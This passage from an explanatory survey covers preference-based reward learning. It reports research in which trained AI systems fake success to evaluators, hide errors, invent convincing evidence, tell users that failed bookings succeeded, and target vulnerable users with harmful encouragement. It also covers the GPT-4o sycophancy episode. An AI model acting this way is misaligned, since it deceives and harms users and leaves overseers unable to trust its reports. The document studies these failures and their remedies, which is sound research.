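Collecting new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour prevented the endless volleys in Pong, and it was also the most effective remedy that Bakshi and Bose tested. On the drawer task, hard search earned an average return of 504 when all 500 synthetic labels compared old recordings, and 834 when half of them were used on the planner's own runs. Adding a penalty for plans on which five reward models disagreed raised the return to 975, above the imitation policy's 898.

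Tien and colleagues alternated between training and labelling for 50 rounds without similar success. In each round, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and trained the reward model and the policy a little further. Test error remained very low, but the policies remained poor. They didn't establish why. The reward models in the HalfCheetah experiments also failed with new agents, even though those experiments used fresh comparisons throughout. Comparisons of an agent's latest behaviour correct the errors that this agent is exploiting, but they don't teach the reward model about the task more broadly.

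Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to get that broader picture from existing recordings. In one of their grid worlds, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. In good runs, the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, so the water is still when it succeeds. A reward model can easily learn to reward still water, and an agent can then earn reward by standing still anywhere.

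The method picks the recorded run whose rank is likely to reveal most about the reward, and asks a person to place it in a complete ranking of the earlier runs. Placing a run in a list of 32 takes about five questions if each one halves the possible positions. This gives 32 labelled pairs, because every run above it is better and every run below is worse. In a version of the task with lava to avoid, agents earned 17.7 on average, compared with 8.7 for ordinary comparisons. The method did better mainly because its reward models learned the wrong goal less often. Each method was tested only five times, so the statistical evidence is modest. A wrong answer could also do more harm than usual, since it can misplace a run and mislabel many pairs at once.

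Neither method can add behaviour that nobody has recorded. If the spoon never goes behind the head in any recorded run, choosing better comparisons won't show that this is bad.

### Asking people for their reasons

A choice between two clips doesn't reveal which difference between them mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) therefore adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "because the cube is larger".

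A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. The method then splits each clip's score into a part along that direction and a remainder. Suppose the reason is size, and clip A, in which a robot picks up a large red cube, scores 7, with 3 from size and 4 from colour. Clip B, in which it picks up a small blue cube, scores 1, all from size. An ordinary reward model could predict a preference for A mostly from colour, but the new method has to predict it from the size scores alone. One version of the loss also penalises the squared difference between the remainders, here (4 − 0)² = 16, which pushes the colour score towards zero.

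The researchers tested this on simulated tasks in which the right cube was always the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. The test then swapped the colours. With two training tasks, adding reasons raised the model's accuracy on the swapped comparisons from 60% to 82% for picking up and from 82% to 94% for placing. From camera images, where colour is more prominent, accuracy on picking up rose from 17% to 71%. The model without reasons scored only 17% because it was mostly following colour. Agents that learned from the better rewards also succeeded more often. In a set of four tasks, however, accuracy on pulling fell from 91% to 86% with reasons.

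People don't have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy on the picking task was still 78%. Using reasons alone, without the penalty on the remainder, lowered average accuracy on the two tasks from 87% to 73%.

All the reasons in these tests came from a program that knew the true reason. People may give a reason that sounds good but did not determine their choice, or leave out something they take for granted. It also isn't clear that a reason would have prevented the feeding robot's failure. "Because the spoon is closer to the mouth" is true of every good run, but it fits a reward for moving backwards just as well unless the model already represents closeness.

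### Checking a reward before using it

Test accuracy can be misleading, so researchers have looked for better checks. EPIC and several related measures compare a learned reward with the true one, so they can only be used in test tasks where the true reward is known. Even there, they can mislead. In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that the EPIC distance grew when samplers trained longer, yet new agents trained on the learned reward did no worse.

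The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the running score in the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, can be computed without the true reward. But like test accuracy, it can be high for a reward model that trains a bad agent if the runs cover too narrow a range of behavior. The feeding robot's reward model ordered 97.6% of its test pairs correctly. Without ties, that gives a coefficient of 0.976 − 0.024, or about 0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1.

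A less accurate reward model does not necessarily train a worse agent. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models that differed markedly in how accurately they predicted preferences trained about equally good policies across 12 simulated tasks.

A reward model's overall accuracy may also hide low accuracy on the failure that matters. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time on Luo and colleagues' drawer task. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to chance. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise.

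Luo and colleagues propose a check for that one kind of failure. In a second task, a robot arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block, next to a decoy of another colour. In one of three arrangements, Robometer gave stacks with the decoy an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The researchers used the check to predict that training would make stacking the decoy more common in that arrangement but not in the other two. After training, stacks with the decoy rose from 20% of runs to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the others. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, but it works only for failures that somebody has thought of and can label.

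Bakshi and Bose recommend testing a reward model on the plans it will have to choose between. One of their models predicted 88% of held-out comparisons on the drawer task, yet its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. They also prove how much of a predicted improvement survives in the worst case:

guaranteed gain = predicted gain − σ × s.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors across the candidate plans, and s measures how selective the planner is. If the planner divides its weight equally among the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1).

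Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The top plan scores about 2.8 above average, but s is about 16, so the guaranteed gain is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2. If the planner uses the best 64 plans, their average score is about 1.27 above the mean and s is 1.73, so the guaranteed gain is 1.27 − 0.5 × 1.73 = 0.40. Being less selective can therefore guarantee an improvement when taking the top-scoring plan does not. Unlike the bound on training error, this bound depends only on errors among the plans that the planner considers.

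Using it requires an estimate of σ. Disagreement between five reward models underestimated σ by a factor of up to 2.8, because models that learn from the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead ranked 100 pairs of the planner's candidates and set the search strength by how often the model agreed with the rankings. When a program ranked these pairs by true return, the arm succeeded in every run on the drawer task and a second task, sliding a plate. It kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return, so planning was safe on these two tasks but still worse than not planning.

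The result was less reassuring when people did the ranking. When the rankings came from the author who had labelled the reward model's training data, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it hardly searched and opened the drawer every time.

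## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Labels can be systematically wrong when the evaluator can't see what the agent really did. In OpenAI's 2017 work on learning from preferences, people judged videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

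The robot could learn this trick without intending to deceive anyone. Early in training, its hand moves almost at random and sometimes stops in front of the object. On video this looks like a grasp, so people prefer those clips, and training makes the movement more common. The movement is also easier than grasping the object, so the robot will probably discover it first. New comparisons prevented the endless volleys in Pong, but here they would reinforce the trick, because people would keep preferring the same clips.

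### What a judge learns from an observation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their theory, the agent has access to the full state of its environment, but the person sees only an observation of it, such as a camera image or a log file. Different states can produce the same observation. After seeing the observations o from a run, the person has a belief B(s | o), the probability that the sequence of states s produced them. The person values the run at its average true return G under this belief:

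observed return = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s).

The person then chooses between two runs by the usual logistic formula, with observed returns in place of true ones. If a given state always produces the same observation, a standard reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns exactly this observed return, up to a constant. An agent trained with that reward model therefore maximises how good its runs look to the person.

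The judge in Lang and colleagues' model makes mistakes because it doesn't know which policy produced the run. A judge who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment would value that policy correctly on average, even without seeing anything. Lang and colleagues call their assumptions about the judge optimistic, since real people also make other mistakes.

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its observed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. Averaged over all of a policy's runs,

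observed return = true return + overestimation − underestimation.

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and a higher observed return.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, and a lower true return.

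An overjustifying agent gives the judge a more accurate picture but sacrifices too much task performance to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic. It compares two policies, one optimal only for the observed return and the other optimal only for the true return. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above, because the first policy has a higher observed return and a lower true return. Either its overestimation must be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation must be lower, which is overjustification.

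Neither definition mentions intent. The theorem also covers DPO.

### A hidden error and a long log

Suppose an agent installs software and a person judges it by a log. A successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −4, and doing nothing 0. Half of all attempts succeed. The agent can hide error messages, which leaves the log of a failed attempt empty, just as it is when the agent does nothing. A hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to repair. The person believes that 20% of empty logs conceal a failure, so they value an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

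| Choice | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −1 |

Training on the observed return produces an agent that hides errors. Its average overestimation error is 2, compared with 0 for the honest installer, so its behavior is deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious judge, who believed that more than 80% of empty logs concealed a failure, would prevent this, because showing errors would look better than hiding them. But too much suspicion can lead the agent to act when it should do nothing. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed and the person attributes 90% of empty logs to hidden failures. Doing nothing is now the best choice, with a true return of 0, but the person estimates its return at −4.5. An attempt that doesn't hide errors has a return of −3, which the person estimates correctly, so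 the trained agent makes an attempt that will probably fail. This is overjustification, and Lang and colleagues got the same outcome in one of their tests with a suspicious judge.

In another case of overjustification, the agent adds clutter to its output. Suppose an installation worth 6 leaves no message when it succeeds, and the agent can add a detailed log that is worth −2 to the reader. The person believes that silence means success 40% of the time and that otherwise the agent did nothing. They therefore value a silent installation at 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and one with a detailed log at its true value, 6 − 2 = 4. The agent learns to write detailed logs, and the true return falls from 6 to 4.

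If the person becomes 90% confident that silence means success, they value silence at 5.4 and the agent stops producing long logs. But the agent now has a reason to do nothing, because doing nothing is also silent. To the person, it looks as good as a quiet installation, and better if the installation might fail and print an error.

Lang and colleagues trained agents on two scenarios of this kind with a simulated judge, varying the judge's beliefs and the penalty for hiding errors or writing long logs. In the first scenario, the agent changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted. In the second, the predictions were right in all but four cases.

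### When knowing the belief repairs the reward

A developer who knew what the evaluator believed could fit the reward model by treating each preference as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened, rather than of what did happen. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, two return functions are indistinguishable if their averages under the evaluator's belief differ by the same constant for every observation. The ambiguity is the set of differences that remain possible. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

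In the error-hiding scenario, the return function remains ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Suppose the person believes that 10% of success logs come from runs with hiding on, and values every success at 6. A return function that gives 5 to a success with hiding off and 15 to a success with hiding on has the same average, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. It fits every comparison equally well, but an agent trained on it would hide errors.

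In the long-log scenario, the ambiguity disappears because the return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states, and no wrong return function of that form fits all the comparisons.

Lang and colleagues tested the repair in four cases, two from each scenario. Standard training failed in all four, while training with the correct belief model found the best policy in three and failed in one of the error-hiding cases. The researchers attribute its success in the other error-hiding case to luck, because ambiguity remained there too. Some of the return functions that fit the comparisons can lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the person's beliefs.

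If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred return. Writing down a belief model at all is the larger obstacle, because the theory requires a probability for every possible sequence of states, and nobody thinks about a robot or a computer that way.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. The true return is a weighted sum of the features a run actually has, and the person's feedback is a sum with the same weights over the features the person believes it has. In the hand-and-camera example, a developer who knew that the person believed the robot had grasped the ball would credit the grasp rather than the position of the hand.

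In one of their examples, a person evaluates two working programs that contain the same kind of security flaw. The person notices the flaw in the first program and gives that program −3, but misses it in the second and gives that one 2. A developer who knows what the person noticed can infer from the second score that working code is worth 2, and from the first that the flaw subtracts 5. The developer can therefore correct the second program's score to −3.

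The repair fails if the person never notices a flaw in any program, because the feedback then fits any value for flaws, including a positive one. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity of this kind. Without other knowledge about the reward, completeness requires that the person sometimes believe each flaw is present, if that flaw can occur and affects the return. People can therefore misread some runs, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind of flaw.

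Other knowledge can sometimes make up for what the evaluator can't see. In a two-by-two grid modelled on the robot hand, a hand has to press a button, but the evaluator sees the grid from one side and can't always tell whether the hand is at the button or behind it. If the developer knows that only pressing can earn a reward, the feedback determines the return, but only if the developer also knows that the scene's orientation doesn't matter.

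Nobody has a list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré also ask when a substitute model of the person's beliefs is good enough. They prove that a belief model works if it is complete and "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of return and feedback that the true one can. They propose building such a model from a large neural network, with its internal activity as the list of features. The developer would fit a weight for each feature using the network's representation of what the person saw, then apply the same weights to its representation of the full run.

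The proposal requires the network to miss what the person misses. When the information is absent from the person's observation, giving the network only that observation may be enough. When the person has the information but doesn't understand it, the network has to imitate a less capable reader. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical evaluator or using a version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, partly because a network that imitates a person's answers may still represent the truth internally. They did not test any of it.

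### When the learner has to guess the state

The learner may lack information too, as with the feeding robot whose reward model had no data on where the food was. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that estimates the hidden state at each step from its observations and an imperfect model of the environment. The learner then fits a Bradley-Terry reward to these estimates.

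Errors in the environment model cause errors in the estimated states, which distort the reward. Each step adds a new error of at most c and carries over a fraction α of the old one, so the expected error in the learner's beliefs never exceeds c/(1 − α). This bound is 2c if α is 0.5 and 10c if α is 0.9. It requires α to be below 1, which in the theory holds only if the influence of earlier states fades quickly.

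Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the reward error separates the part caused by having too few comparisons from the part caused by the environment model. More comparisons shrink only the first part, so a developer with a poor environment model gains little by paying for more of them.

### Judges with too little time

Evaluators can have access to everything and still see only part of it because they lack time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

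The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different rewards, one based on general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on human judgments of arguments about such passages. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people wrote in a pilot study. The table shows how often people approved of the models' output, and how often they accepted wrong output before and after training.

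| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong output accepted, before | Wrong output accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. Evaluators didn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. When models trained on true correctness were wrong, they misled people far less often.

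Other researchers often cited this as evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right even though it can't learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

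They then reran the general-reward version with the full text, a newer model that could fit it, and step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

Chandna and colleagues reran only this version and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

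The human results still show that those particular models misled people more after training, but they give little evidence of how often this happens when both the model and the judge have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and other evidence supports this. For example, in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that small language-model agents rewarded only for outcomes came to rely on forbidden shortcuts.

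### Judging before the outcome is known

Sometimes evaluators can't see part of a run because it hasn't happened yet. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat doesn't know whether the television it recommended will be any good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on such ratings, using a larger language model to play the customer. Only the chatbots could see a table of each product's features.

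Each purchase received a score based on whether it met the customer's requirement. Buying nothing scored 0, and an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. During training, the customers' satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution.

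To fix this, the researchers simulated what happened after the purchase and showed it to the customer before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and the purchase score then rose together, and the purchase score ended above zero. The simulation can be inaccurate and still help, but it must be independent of what the chatbot said, so that exaggerating a product's qualities can't improve the simulated outcome. In a separate online study with human participants, the chatbots trained this way also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction than those trained on immediate ratings.

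## Chatbots trained on approval over whole conversations

A user who rates a chatbot after a conversation is part of the task, unlike the contractors who judged Atari clips in 2017. The chatbot's earlier replies affect what the user says next, what they want and whether they approve at the end. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by helping the user or by changing the user's idea of what would help.

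### One reply or a whole conversation

In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the chatbot's next reply. The user's answer then produces the next state. Developers usually simplify this by having judges compare two possible replies to the same conversation.

Shani and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that the judge often can't know which reply is better. Suppose a user asks for a good laptop. One reply names a model, and the other asks what the laptop is for. Naming a model looks more helpful, but asking is better if the chatbot then uses the answer well, and the judge hasn't seen whether it does. Similarly, a seller's high opening price may be a blunder or the start of a good bargaining strategy.

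Comparing single replies would be enough if people took later turns into account when judging them, as they do under the regret model of preferences. Shani and colleagues avoid relying on this assumption by having the judge compare two finished conversations that started from the same prompt. The label doesn't identify which reply made the difference, so the algorithm has to assign credit to individual replies.

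### Learning from finished conversations

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) uses a network that takes two finished conversations and predicts how likely the judge is to prefer the first. Because it compares conversations instead of scoring each one, it allows for circular preferences, where judges usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, known as a Nash equilibrium.

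In each round of training, the chatbot holds pairs of conversations with a simulated user, and the network compares the results. The value of a reply is the chance that a conversation continuing from it will beat one of the chatbot's usual conversations, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The new probability of the reply is proportional to

(original probability)^(αη) × (current probability)^(1 − αη) × e^(η × value).

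Here η is the learning rate, and α sets how strongly training pulls the chatbot back towards the original model.

Suppose a teaching chatbot starts half its lessons with a lecture and half by asking how the student likes to learn. Lessons that start with a lecture beat its usual lessons 40% of the time, and those that start with the question do so 60% of the time. If η is 1 and α is 0, the odds of asking rise by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.55. In the next round, the chatbot's lessons are compared with those of this improved version. Shani and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update, with α above 0, leads to the equilibrium.

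They tested a neural-network version on simulated lessons in which the teacher doesn't know at the start whether the student prefers lectures, discussion or hands-on work. Gemini Ultra judged the lessons in place of humans. The table shows how often it preferred lessons from the best version of MTPO to those from three other methods.

| Other method | Smaller model (770 million parameters) | Larger model (3 billion parameters) |
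|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 91% | 96% |
| Reward model for single replies | 72% | 95% |
| Reward model for whole conversations | 71% | 86% |

Without MTPO, chatbots trained with a reward model for whole conversations also beat those trained with one for single replies, winning 55% of comparisons with the smaller model and 82% with the larger one.

The researchers also tried completing the conversation after each of two possible replies, so the judge could see where each one led. With another language model as the judge, a chatbot trained this way still lost 59% of comparisons with one trained on a reward model for whole conversations. One likely reason is that the completed conversations show what the old chatbot would do next, which becomes less relevant as training changes the chatbot.

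Gemini Ultra provided both the training preferences and the final judgments in the table. The percentages therefore measure how well each method matched Gemini Ultra's preferences, not whether real students would learn more.

In a second test, the chatbot sold cars to simulated customers, and a program preferred conversations that ended in a higher price. MTPO reached an average price score of 58.6, about the same as reinforcement learning on the price itself (58.4) and better than a fitted reward model (53.2). Because the program compared conversations only by price, the chatbot learned to get more money out of its customers. Training on whole conversations can make a chatbot better at steering people, and whether they benefit depends on what the training rewards.

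### Use in 2025 and 2026

Published training methods still rely mainly on judgments of single replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers have not yet widely adopted preferences over multi-turn interactions. *MUSIC* (2025) reports that the common preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges or of conversations that differ only in the last turn, and proposes adding artificial pairs of conversations that differ throughout.

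Some newer systems use the whole conversation as context but still judge one reply at a time. The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model whose reward model compares the next reply with a reference reply, given the dialogue so far. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports training a chatbot on entire simulated conversations, using the average score of the individual replies as the reward. The chatbot exploited the same weaknesses in the reward model as it had when trained on one reply at a time.

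### Training on the approval of simulated users

Companies also receive judgments from their own users, who click thumbs up or thumbs down for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot might learn from such approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used four simulated settings:

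- **Therapy:** users describe a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and want encouragement to continue.
- **Booking:** users ask for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails, and they can't see the error.
- **Advice:** users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they do it, they enjoy it and give the chatbot better ratings afterwards.
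- **Politics:** users ask questions that reveal their own opinions.

A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the 1/16 of conversations with the highest average ratings as thumbs up and the 1/16 with the lowest as thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot on these unpaired examples with KTO and repeated the process with new conversations.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that taking medication from work to sell was "more like a temporary loan". In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk users out of the trip.

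### Targeting two users in a hundred

In those first experiments, harmful replies could win the approval of every simulated user. Williams and colleagues call such users gameable. In the therapy setting, they then mixed gameable users with others who rewarded good advice. The chatbot had access to notes that described the gameable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

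An example with invented ratings shows why training on approval can favor treating gameable users differently. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 3 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average rating is 7.92 when everyone gets honest advice and 3.12 when everyone gets encouragement. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else honest advice raises the average to 8.02, the highest of the three. This is only 0.10 higher than with honest advice for everyone, so a developer who watches average satisfaction would hardly notice the change.

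The chatbot could identify gullible users without being told who they were. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target users who liked red. In another, gameable and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. It used the conversation to find out whom it could exploit, and training on isolated replies gives it no chance to practise this.

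### Safeguards that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples from public safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). However, these tests were poor at detecting the problem, since the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original when 2% of users were gameable.

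The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from travelling, a behavior the filter often missed. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that remained and still produced openly harmful replies.

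### What carries over to real users

These experiments don't show how many real users are gameable, because the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. The researchers also call parts of the set-up unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails and the harmful actions that lead to better ratings. The results suggest that a small group of gameable users is enough to produce the harmful behaviour if the chatbot can recognise them. Training larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, produced similar behaviour.

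Replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with pairwise comparisons would probably not help if the same users did the comparing. A user who gives encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 4 would also choose encouragement when shown both. Paid judges are harder to target because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it, as Williams and colleagues point out. The chatbot can still exploit weaknesses that many judges share.

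The experiments provide less evidence about long conversations, because the chatbot wrote only one or two replies in each of the main tests. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm didn't increase much further. They expect that better algorithms for long conversations would make manipulation more effective.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after Williams and colleagues first posted their paper, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

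The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The same kind of feedback then misled OpenAI about whether to release the model. The small share of users who had it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. It later said this was "the wrong call".

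The case shows that a chatbot can please trial users and still be harmful enough to withdraw. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. OpenAI also does not say in its account whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, as the simulated chatbots did.

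### Measurements with real users

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a cleaner test of training on approval in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would add a heart to a reply, which happens for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of this reward and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

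| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Goodbyes increased because the reward model credited farewells for the hearts that users often leave as a pleasant conversation ends. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the chatbot learned to end conversations early. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish.

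Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious effects in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used a classifier to flag conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users let Claude make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Severe cases involving false beliefs, the most common kind, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe had a higher rate of thumbs up than average.

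These ratings can't show how the same users would have responded to a more careful reply. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment that comes closer, comparing sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots. People who discussed a personal conflict with the sycophantic one rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict.

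A reward model trained on more than raw approval may be less harmful. Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment. This didn't much change the share of replies that did so, which suggests that the reward model neither encouraged the behaviour nor reliably prevented it.

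### Asking for a judgment later

A natural remedy is to ask users again once they know how things turned out. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The best evidence that later judgments can help comes from Liang and colleagues' work on shopping chatbots. In their human study, 200 people shopped with one of two chatbots, rated it from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met their needs, and rated it again.

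| The chatbot trained on | First rating | Later rating | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one led to much worse purchases. The later ratings revealed the difference. But shopping is a favourable case, because the outcome is quick and easy to check. The researchers also told participants what to look for, so the chatbot could mislead them about the products but had little opportunity to change what they wanted.

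Delaying feedback doesn't help if the chatbot has also influenced the later judgment. In the advice setting of Williams and colleagues, users gave the better ratings after they had acted on harmful advice and enjoyed the result, so the later feedback rewarded the manipulation.

As a long-term signal, return visits are easier to collect than users' considered opinions, but they may reward the wrong behaviour. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. People in the sycophancy experiment expected to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder for a reward model to predict.

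Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that later judgments from real users might work when the users come to regret what they did. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this had far fewer thumbs up than average. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still had more thumbs up than average, and most users who had acted on such beliefs, for example by ending a relationship, continued to hold them. Asking these users again later would probably have produced another thumbs up.

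## Mistaken, conflicting and hostile labels

When a chatbot manipulates users, their ratings are still sincere. Labels can also distort a reward model because labelers make mistakes, because they want different things, or because some of them answer dishonestly.

### Simulated teachers with one flaw each

With human judges, researchers can't easily tell which kind of error hurt the agent, because nobody knows exactly what reward the judges have in mind. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced the judges with a program that has one known flaw at a time. It starts from an ideal teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher true partial return. The flawed versions are:

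- a mistaken teacher, which gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is
- a random teacher, which chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities and so errs mostly on close pairs
- a short-sighted teacher, which counts each step's reward 10% less than the next step's, so that the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight
- a skipping teacher, which gives no label when both clips have returns below a threshold
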